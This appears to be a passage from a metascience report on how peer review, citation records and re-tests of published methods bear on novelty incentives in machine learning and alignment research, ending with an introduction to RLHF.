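Evaluators may treat surprising ideas differently in proposals and papers because only a finished paper has results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased evaluators reject surprising proposals but welcome the finished papers. Suppose a reviewer thinks a surprising idea has a 10 per cent chance of being right and would be worth 5 if it were, while a safe idea has an 80 per cent chance and would be worth 1. Before the work is done, the expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the reviewer funds the safe idea. If good results then raise both chances to 90 per cent, the values become 4.5 and 0.9, and the reviewer prefers the surprising paper. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy said that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage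 at earlier stages, when it is much less clear whether they will work.

The studies also measured novelty differently. A keyword pair that has never occurred in the medical literature departs further from existing work than a rare pairing of two journals. Boudreau's most novel proposals may resemble the journal papers with few conventional elements, which also did badly. If so, the studies agree that some novelty helps, but that a lot of it hurts when there are few conventional elements alongside it. Editors may also explain part of the difference in results, since the journals' preference for novelty came mostly from them and the grant experiment had no editors.

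An alignment funder reading a plan to study systems that nobody has built is in the same position as the grant evaluators, while a conference reviewer's position is closer to that of the journals. But neither study measured the kind of method novelty at issue in the complaint about elaborate methods. A paper that adds a new term to a standard training objective for language models cites the same venues as the paper it modifies and would have nearly the same keywords. It would score as barely novel on both measures, though a conference reviewer might see a new method.

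### Two committees and the same papers

Machine learning has better experiments on how consistent reviewers are than on what they prefer. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the outcome in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment.

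| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580, including 118 that authors withdrew |
| Split decisions if both committees had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have been different if other people had reviewed the submissions. Committees agreed more often about which papers to reject. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. The two committees agreed least about which papers to select for talks or highlighted posters. They chose 29 and 25 papers, and only 3 were on both lists. The figures for 2014 are rough because the sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence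 put the plausible range for agreement on accepted papers at about 38 to 64 per cent.

In both years the disagreement must come from the committees, since they reviewed the same paper. The experiments can't show whether reviewers favour novelty, because they didn't vary the papers' characteristics. Committees could disagree often without any bias, and a shared bias could make them agree perfectly.

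Cortes and Lawrence treated each review score as the sum of three parts: a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, the reviewer's general strictness, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for strictness, about half of the variation in scores was individual opinion. Cortes and Lawrence also found a hint that originality is especially hard to agree on.

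Reviewers in 2014 also marked whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact, or merely incremental. The two committees' marks had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the main scores. A mark with only two values would correlate less anyway, but later evidence also shows reviewers disagreeing about novelty. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, studied 182 ICLR papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length. They used a language model to compare the reviews and found that two reviewers of the same paper reached the same conclusion about its novelty only 63 per cent of the time.

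High scores didn't predict influence either. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and later citations, partly because accepted papers have similar scores. The "different enough" mark had a slightly higher correlation with citations, at 0.16. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.22, and one rejected paper later had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers could recognise weak papers to some extent, but they couldn't tell which of the good ones would be influential.

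### What noise does to authors

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models the 2026 ICLR decisions as a cut-off on average scores. In that model, about 30 per cent of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one step.

Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of careful work. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6, and two more months of testing would raise a paper's expected average from 5.5 to 6.5. If committees' averages vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 0.5, the testing raises the chance of acceptance from 16 to 84 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance rises only from 31 to 69 per cent. In the second case, the author could skip the testing and submit the paper to three such conferences in turn. If their decisions were independent, the paper would have a 67 per cent chance of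 being accepted by at least one, nearly the same as the better paper's chance with one submission.

The 2021 experiment provides some causal evidence that authors respond to their odds of acceptance. It sent randomly chosen papers to two committees, and their authors knew that one acceptance would normally be enough. After the first reviews, authors with one committee withdrew 45 per cent more often than authors with two. Some authors with two committees also wrote a detailed reply only to the one that had scored them higher. But these are decisions about finished papers, and neither experiment tracked what authors worked on next. Authors may also worry too little about randomness in review, because the median author in 2021 expected a 70 per cent chance of acceptance when the actual rate was about 26 per cent.

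Inconsistent reviewing gives researchers another reason to prefer several small papers to one ambitious one, but it also helps any paper that the average reviewer would reject. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, because a shared mistake would shut out one type of paper everywhere. If many reviewers dislike simple methods, for example, inconsistent committees still accept some papers that use them.

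### Novelty scores at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews on OpenReview, which lets researchers compare scores with decisions. In 2022 and 2023, the form asked reviewers to rate a paper's technical and empirical "novelty and significance". A sample form in *SC4ANM* (2025), a study on predicting novelty scores, includes the rating "The contributions are significant and somewhat new". A reviewer who thought a method was old but important had to combine both opinions in one score.

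In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected the 100 papers rated highest and the 100 rated lowest for technical novelty, and did the same for empirical novelty, using only papers on which reviewers largely agreed. Predicting that ICLR had accepted the high-rated papers and rejected the low-rated ones was correct for 93.5 per cent of papers for technical novelty and 97 per cent for empirical novelty. ICLR almost always rejected a paper when all its reviewers considered it low in novelty.

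Liu and Zhai give good reasons to doubt that this shows an enormous novelty premium. They tried several automatic measures of novelty, and most barely matched the reviewers' ratings. The exception was a language model that rated each paper after reading summaries of related work. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai instead gave the model summaries that belonged to a random other paper, the correlation hardly changed (0.68). The model was evidently responding to something in the title and abstract that also went with acceptance, rather than comparing the paper with earlier work. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

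Liu and Zhai conclude that reviewers' novelty scores are confounded with their opinion of the paper's overall quality. A reviewer who likes a paper may call it novel for that reason, and one who has decided against it can always complain that it isn't novel enough. The sample contains only papers at the extremes, so the 93.5 and 97 per cent figures can't be extended to the many papers in the middle, where a premium for novelty would decide most outcomes.

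More recent ICLR forms ask for separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), the overall rating correlates most strongly with the contribution score, then with soundness. The overall ratings largely determine the decision. In *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), simple statistical models given only these ratings predicted acceptance correctly about 91 per cent of the time. These correlations don't show whether reviewers are rewarding novelty or usefulness, because a plain method that works much better than its rivals could also earn a high contribution score.

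### Criteria that reviewers leave out

Reviewers may also reward things they don't mention. For *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected reviews of 26,731 papers from 46 conferences, most of them in computer science. They paired papers whose scores differed clearly and asked a language model to suggest why one had done better. They asked for new suggestions whenever some pairs remained unexplained. After four rounds, 20 suggestions covered 97 per cent of the pairs.

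Before it was given any papers, the model mostly generated textbook criteria such as theoretical rigour. The criteria that explained the most pairs were about storytelling and how a paper connects with other literature. Five such criteria made up 61 per cent of what the model relied on, but only 21 per cent of what human reviewers mentioned. The qualities that reviewers openly praised or criticised explained 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

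Bao and colleagues infer that reviewers reward a good story even though their reviews discuss rigour. That would help explain why authors attach a new name and a new component to a modest improvement, since collecting and cleaning more data makes a poor story. But the evidence is indirect. The model read summaries written by another model, and a summary conveys a good story better than it conveys a carefully tuned baseline. In a check on 1,000 judgements, the model gave the same answer from the full text 89 per cent of the time, but a language model may judge rigour poorly even with the whole paper. Reviewers may also have favoured papers with good stories because those papers were better.

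In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) studied whether reviewers favour abstracts with long non-technical words. In 2018, ICLR papers whose abstracts were one standard deviation more complex scored 0.14 standard deviations higher. By 2025 this advantage had disappeared. Zheng tested whether the papers or the reviewers had changed, using 81,850 machine-written reviews of papers from the same years, all produced in early 2025 with one family of models and one prompt. The machine reviewers favoured complex wording about equally in papers from every period, so the change probably came from the human reviewers.

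Zheng's explanation is that language models made elaborate prose easy to produce, so it stopped being a sign of effort. Coding agents have also made it easier to add extra components to a method, and reviewers might learn to discount those in the same way. This is speculation, because Zheng studied wording rather than methods and didn't assign the wording at random.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have directly tested whether reviewers mark down simple methods. ACL Rolling Review's warning to its reviewers suggests that some do, and other researchers have complained about the incentives. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argues that reviewers should prefer a paper with one simple idea and two negative results to one that combines three ideas for the same improvement without testing them separately. The paper doesn't measure what reviewers do, but its comparison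 provides most of the design for an experiment that could.

Experimenters would start with real projects in which a team built a method from several components, removed them one at a time and found that a single component produced the whole improvement. The team would write two honest versions of the paper, one presenting only that component and the other the full method. The two versions would have the same scores, baselines, length and writing quality. Each reviewer would get one version at random.

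That comparison would measure a penalty for simplicity, but critics also accuse the reward system of favoring novelty, and the two biases usually overlap because simple methods are often old. Experimenters can't easily change how novel a method is, but they can change how novel reviewers believe it to be. Half of the copies of each version could cite an invented earlier paper that had supposedly used the same method on another task, and the experimenters would tell reviewers afterwards that the paper was made up. If the citation lowered both versions' scores equally, and the simple version otherwise scored as well as the elaborate one, reviewers would be rewarding novelty without penalizing simplicity. If the elaborate version scored higher even when reviewers believed that both methods were old, they would be rewarding complexity itself.

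The experiment would be feasible. Given the variation between reviewers that Cortes and Lawrence measured, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on a ten-point scale would require roughly 95 reviews of each of the four versions, or 380 in all. Detecting a quarter-point difference would require about 1,500, still fewer than the roughly 2,600 extra reviews needed for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Ideally, the reviewers would be volunteers whose scores don't affect real decisions, although people may review less harshly when nothing is at stake. The studies of conference reviews pool alignment papers with all others, so a separate batch of alignment papers would show whether reviewers treat that field differently.

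## What publication and citation records show about researchers' choices

Publication records cover tens of millions of researchers' choices about what to work on, along with the citations that followed. Most published work stays close to what is already known. Papers that depart from it are more likely to become very influential, but their citation counts vary more and recognition can take years. It is much harder to tell from these records why scientists choose the projects they do, and few studies examine machine learning separately.

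### Scoring novelty by computer

Nobody can read 20 million papers, so these studies use automatic measures of novelty. Each measure counts a feature of a paper's references or wording that tends to appear when the paper contains a new idea.

| Measure | What counts as novel | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual journal pairs | Citing two journals that papers rarely cite together | Misses a new method that cites the usual literature |
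| First-time journal pairs | Citing two journals that no earlier paper cited together | Gives most papers a score of zero |
| New words or phrases | A term that no earlier title or abstract contains | Counts a new name for an old idea |
| Distance from earlier papers | Text unlike that of the most similar earlier paper | Misses a new idea on a crowded topic |

The novelty measures barely agree with each other. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023), in *Beyond Citations*, computed them for 75 million papers published between 1901 and 2023. Correlations between the journal-pair measures and the text measures ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, and the two journal-pair measures were almost uncorrelated with each other. Part of the problem is that most papers score zero on several measures while a few have enormous scores, which makes ordinary correlations hard to interpret. But a paper that counts as novel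 in one study could easily count as routine in another that uses a different measure.

Arts and colleagues also compared 584 papers that had led to a Nobel Prize with other papers from the same journals and years. Of the prize-winning papers, 55 per cent introduced a new phrase, such as "polymerase chain reaction", compared with 24 per cent of the others. After adjustments for text length and number of references, the journal-pair measures didn't distinguish the two groups. In a similar test, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, found that unusual journal pairs did distinguish the prize-winners, though much less strongly than new combinations of words. Both tests favour measures that detect successful ideas, because new ideas that fail don't win Nobel Prizes.

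A better check on novelty measures is to ask researchers about their own work. Shibayama and colleagues had authors rate the novelty of 2,226 of their own papers. The measure that best matched the ratings was distance from earlier papers, but the match was loose. A paper one standard deviation more distant had 33 per cent higher odds of being rated novel by its author, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. The measures did worst on papers that contradicted the mainstream, which is the kind of novelty closest to surprise. The survey covered seven fields but not computer science.

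Liu and Zhai tested ten text-based systems for measuring novelty on AI papers, using a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of novelty. For example, adding a copy of a paper to the earlier literature should lower that paper's score. A simple distance measure passed this test every time. When Liu and Zhai instead reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and scattered them across different earlier papers, the measure lowered the paper's score only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper as a reason to doubt a submission's novelty. Adding the earlier paper lowered the submission's score in a quarter of these cases and made no difference in the rest, so the measure usually misses the kind of overlap that reviewers complain about.

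Systems that read whole papers may measure novelty better. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, describes a competition in which 30 teams tried to predict how more than 41,000 experts had rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers. The winning system used AI to examine each paper's full text and references. The experts' ratings evidently share something that a machine can predict. It may not be novelty alone, since ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings were hard to separate from their opinion of a paper's quality. If funders adopted such a score, authors could start writing papers to raise it. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* lists perverse incentives among the risks that the organisers plan to examine.

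For now, the measures are usable for averages over very large groups of papers, and unreliable for a single paper or a small field.

### Familiar papers with a few unusual references

The best-known result comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi 2013), which covers 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database. For each pair of journals, the study compared how often papers cited both with how often they would by chance, much as Teplitskiy and colleagues later did. In 1980, for instance, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* alongside *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and alongside *Life Sciences* much less often. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited after eight years. The hit rates for papers from 1990 to 2000 were as follows.

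| | At least a tenth of journal pairs rarer than chance | Fewer rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair more familiar than in most papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Typical pair less familiar | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Only 6.7 per cent of papers had the most successful mixture, a very familiar core with some unusual pairs. Uzzi found the same pattern in other decades and within separate fields. It matches the preference of the journals that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied. Adding odd references wouldn't necessarily give an author the same benefit, because people who read widely may write better papers for other reasons.

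Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter measure of novelty and followed papers for longer. They searched the references of 661,643 papers published in 2001 for pairs of journals that no paper had cited together since 1980, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. Eighty-nine per cent of the papers had no new pair. Wang and colleagues classed the top 1 per cent in each field as highly novel and counted citations over 15 years.

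Highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds of being among the 1 per cent most cited in their field than papers with no new pairs. The absolute gain is small, from a chance of about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Highly novel papers also had 15 per cent higher odds of being in the bottom tenth by citations instead of the middle. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. This rule excludes some unsuccessful combinations, so it could make novelty look safer than it is.

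Within the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took nine years to do so. Highly novel papers had 95 per cent higher odds of being highly cited in other fields, but never gained a clear advantage in their own. A hiring committee of specialists looking at two years of citations would therefore see the early disadvantage of highly novel work and miss its later advantage in other fields.

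This partly supports Bhattacharya and Packalen's argument that rewarding citations discourages early exploration. So does Arts and colleagues' finding that fewer than 1 per cent of papers that reuse a new word cite the paper that introduced it. That figure makes the injustice look worse than it is, because it includes words such as "photon", which nobody now needs a reference to use. It still suggests that people who pioneer a subject can lose most of the credit once their idea becomes common knowledge.

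Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors (average citations per recent article) about 17 per cent lower than those of journals that published comparable papers. They suspect that leading journals resist novel work. But the editors studied in the previous section accepted novel submissions slightly more often than others, so researchers may be sending such work to less prominent journals from the start.

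### How often scientists take risks

Citation rates show what happened to unusual papers, but not how many scientists had the chance to write one. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) came closer to measuring this, using 6.5 million abstracts on biomedical chemistry. It counted a link whenever two chemicals appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 per cent of links repeated known links, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical.

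These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links per known link grew from 22 to 188. Most of the untried links are surely worthless, so the ratio overstates how much scientists were missing. The stable shares are more informative, because they suggest that scientists settle into a habitual level of risk and don't adjust it much as new possibilities open up.

Risky papers earned more citations on average. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But the average return on a risky project also depends on how often such projects fail. If 80 per cent of safe projects lead to a publication, a project on a new link must succeed at least 61 per cent of the time to earn as many citations on average (0.8 × 8.38/11.00), and a project on a new chemical 52 per cent of the time. Foster and colleagues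 thought real success rates were probably lower than that, which would make safe work the better choice for anyone maximising citations. They couldn't check, because failed projects leave no abstracts. If a new-link project also takes 50 per cent longer than a safe one, it earns fewer citations per year even at the same success rate.

Foster and colleagues then asked why anyone takes the risk. They found that winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists, and proposed that some people accept the risk for a chance at fame. The data fit other explanations equally well. Prize-winners may have larger laboratories, or they may be better at spotting which unexplored links are worth trying.

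Work that repeats a link isn't necessarily timid, so the result is weaker support than it may seem for the complaint that science is too cautious. A team that carefully checks a known reaction, or measures it ten times more precisely, also repeats a link, and critics of the novelty premium want more work of that kind. Repeating a link also doesn't rule out method novelty. A laboratory that invented an unnecessarily elaborate way of measuring a familiar reaction would look conservative in these data.

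### Crowded fields and costly moves

Established papers can also remain the most cited because their field has grown too large for anyone to follow. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent. The ranking of the 50 most cited papers also became more stable as fields grew. Its correlation with the next year's ranking was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

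Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. They estimate that 49 per cent of papers in the smaller fields have a positive score, compared with 13 per cent in the largest. They suggest that overloaded readers understand new papers mainly by relating them to famous ones, and that too many new ideas arrive at once for any to gain a following.

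Fields usually grow as they age, so age could explain some of this. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, though they acknowledge that they can't exclude other causes. Some of the stability may also arise because the citation gaps between papers are much wider in a large field, so a few extra citations are less likely to reorder the top 50 than in a small one.

The most-cited papers in a field can stay the same even when the field strongly rewards new methods. If a thousand papers each add a component to the same well-known algorithm and present the result as a new method, they all cite that algorithm and make it more dominant. This isn't always bad, because a simple, scalable method should stay at the top of the list if nothing has beaten it.

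Individual scientists who change direction are also less likely to produce highly cited papers. In "The Pivot Penalty in Research" (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues studied 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2020. They compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited in their recent work. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier research, 7.4 per cent were among the 5 per cent most cited, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest away. This penalty has grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed scientists into new areas, so struggling researchers choosing to move can't be the whole explanation.

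The penalty may be entirely fair, since newcomers know less and may do worse work. It also depends on how far a paper is from its author's past work, which is different from how new the paper is to the field. A physicist who writes a routine paper in a fashionable area of alignment has moved far from past work, while a specialist who poses a strange new question in the same area may have hardly moved. The penalty does explain why people keep working on a familiar type of problem after they have begun to doubt that it matters.

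### AI tools and the range of topics

Using AI may draw scientists further towards well-studied topics. In "Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus", Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. As a group, however, they covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists who built on the same work engaged with each other 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that scientists crowd into areas where data are already plentiful because AI helps most there.

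The career advantages are probably inflated, because productive and well-funded groups are more likely to adopt new tools. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, but it is small and depends on a measure of how much papers differ in wording. Much of this research used machine learning to analyse existing datasets. Language models that write code and run experiments might instead broaden research by making it easier to try an idea in an unfamiliar area, or they might encourage people to run one more variant on a benchmark that is already set up. Evans worked on this study, the chemistry study and the study of large fields, so the three are not fully independent evidence that science is narrowing.

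### Surprising results that fail to replicate

All these studies treat citations as a sign of success, but wrong papers can be highly cited too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined papers in psychology, economics and general science journals whose findings other teams had tried to replicate. According to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*, the analysis covered 80 replications, and papers that failed to replicate received on average 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. In *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

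In UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to interesting results. Surprise could produce the same citation gap even if standards were equal. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, about a third of the positive results were false even at the conventional 5 per cent error rate. If half of the hypotheses had been true, the share would have been only about 6 per cent. Positive results for unlikely hypotheses are also more surprising, so if readers prefer to cite surprising results, false findings will collect more citations even though every study met the same standard.

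The sample is small, and the *Nature* and *Science* comparison rests on 8 failures and 13 successes, so a few famous papers could account for much of the gap. The comparison still undermines any simple argument that novel work must be better because people cite it more. Many citations also reflect little influence. Arts and colleagues mention a survey of 9,000 academics in which more than half of the papers respondents had cited had only a minor influence on them.

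### Machine learning and alignment

The closest thing to such a record for machine learning is Birhane and colleagues' study of the qualities that highly cited papers claimed. Novelty was claimed by 77 per cent of the papers, less often than performance, building on past work, generalisation (89 per cent), quantitative evidence (85 per cent) and efficiency (84 per cent), but more often than simplicity. Only 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project met a need in society.

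On this evidence, machine learning authors routinely claim novelty, but they claim good results more often. Simplicity ranks low, which fits the complaint that authors get little credit for it. The low ranking could also mean that authors with a simple method prefer to advertise its speed or scores, which they can put in a table.

No one seems to have scored alignment papers for novelty and followed what happened to them. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in "Researching Alignment Research", collected papers along with posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work. They sorted this material by topic and traced its growth, but didn't compare what happened to novel and conventional work.

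The existing measures would be a poor fit for such a study. Measures based on pairs of cited journals would reveal little, because alignment papers mostly cite preprints and a handful of conferences. Measures based on new phrases would count every separately named variant of direct preference optimization as a new idea, but would give no credit to a team that tripled the quality of its training data. Citations would also miss some of the most important successes, because a company that adopts a method for its own models may never publish a paper about it.

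Even a good measure would show only what researchers chose, not why. They may have chosen a method because it was useful, because they enjoyed it or because they already had the code. Isolating the effect of rewards would require comparing the same people under different rewards. This could be done in alignment, since many researchers move between universities and companies. If their methods became simpler after they left academia and more elaborate when they returned, that would be evidence that academic incentives matter. The comparison would have to account for companies also giving researchers more computing power and deciding which of their results to publish.

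## Re-tests of published methods: machine learning and preference training

Re-tests run published methods again on the same data and with comparable tuning. They can show whether new methods work better than old ones, while publication records only show which methods researchers worked on. In several areas of machine learning, much of the reported progress disappeared when methods were re-tested. Results have been more mixed for preference training, which uses judgements of a language model's answers to improve it. Most variants of one popular method add little, but some other choices matter a good deal.

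### How a new method can look better than it is

A researcher can report a false improvement without being dishonest. Most machine learning methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher picks before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team tries 20 settings of its own method, it can expect the best one to score about 3.7 points above average. If it runs the baseline once, with someone else's settings, it can expect only an average score. The team would then report a gain of about 3.7 points that comes entirely from tuning.

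Unequal computing budgets have the same effect, since a team can train its own method for longer or build it on a larger network, and so does the choice of datasets. If a new method is as good as the baseline and chance decides which wins on each of eight datasets, the new method has an 86 per cent chance of winning on at least three, and the team can write its paper about those. Unreported failures also distort the wider literature. If 20 teams each test a useless idea at the conventional 5 per cent error rate, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one finds a significant improvement, and the others have little to publish.

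### Re-tests outside alignment

A well-known early re-test concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images by training one network to make them and another to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions, with 100 hyperparameter settings for each on each of four image datasets and nearly the same network design throughout. The experiments required almost seven years of processor time. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently beat one from the original 2014 GAN paper, and they found that a worse version with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget.

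Their results are consistent with more progress than that conclusion suggests. The Wasserstein GAN, a later version, had a better average score than the 2014 version on all four datasets, although the gap on one was negligible. On photographs of celebrities, a modified Wasserstein GAN scored 30 and the 2014 version scored 55 (lower is better). They also kept the network design fixed, so their comparison could not show improvements from better designs. *StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark, found real differences between designs. For example, one produced more varied but lower-quality images than another.

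Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users, fared worse. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on neural-network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. Simple, well-tuned methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. On one dataset, a neural network placed the item a user had chosen among its top five suggestions 42 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for recommending the most popular items to everyone. A larger follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

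Weak baselines can spread from paper to paper. Once a neural network has beaten a badly tuned simple method, later researchers may compare their own networks only with that network. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same kind of thing close together. Researchers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a standard method from 2006. Many had copied their baseline scores from earlier papers, and some of those scores seemed to come from a 2016 implementation that would use only 16 of the 496 possible image pairs in a batch of 32 images.

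Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods with the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning each. Accuracy was roughly flat across methods published from 2006 to 2019. When they combined four trained networks for each method, the 2006 method was the most accurate at matching photographs of birds, and on photographs of cars it trailed the best newer method by less than 4 percentage points. The newer methods had therefore made some progress, but far less than their papers claimed.

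The most systematic count of weak baselines comes from fluid dynamics, where researchers hope that neural networks can solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method and judged that 60 of them (79 per cent) had used a weak baseline. A common mistake was to compare a fast but rough neural network with a standard program running at much higher accuracy, though the standard program also runs faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. In one of the other three, a network reported to be up to 1,000 times faster was 7 times faster.

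They also found a way to measure unreported failures. Experts already knew that one popular type of neural network was slower than standard methods at this task. Of 60 sampled papers that used it, only 8 per cent mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80 per cent of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods.

McGreivy and Hakim blame these problems partly on incentives in machine learning, which reward novel ideas and positive results. They also mention that many machine learning researchers lack expertise in numerical methods, and that people hoping to find uses for machine learning are less interested in reporting where it fails. The re-tests can't show how much each of these causes contributed.

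The re-tests also don't show how common the problem is. People re-test a literature when they already suspect it, and a re-test that confirmed what everyone believed would be hard to publish. These studies got attention partly because their results were surprising, so the reward system does give some credit for checking when the result is embarrassing enough. Closer to alignment, researchers who re-tested sparse autoencoders (an interpretability tool) and defences against inputs designed to fool a model have reported similar disappointments.

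### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Preference training is the part of alignment research where re-tests are most plentiful. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It has three steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers.
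2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The predicted chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The traditional algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

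In the third step, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a copy saved after the first step. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the model could start giving strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

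RLHF is a simple scalable method in Sutton's sense, because nobody has to write rules for what makes an answer good, and developers can improve the result with more comparisons or larger models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes early work at Anthropic with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A single reward model could score both helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger ones handled different mixtures of the two kinds of data better. However, OpenAI found that reward models with up to 175 billion parameters made better predictions but were unstable and expensive, so it used one with 6 billion.

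RLHF is harder to run than to describe. PPO normally needs four models: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. The model being trained also has to write new answers throughout training, which is slow. On two graphics processors (GPUs), training a reward model for *A Long Way to Go* (2023) took one to six hours, and a single PPO run took another 12 to 18.

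Preference training came from industry labs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in 2017, when they used people's comparisons of short video clips to teach simulated robots. OpenAI then used it to train models that write summaries and, in 2022, models that follow instructions. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers have used the method for ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models.

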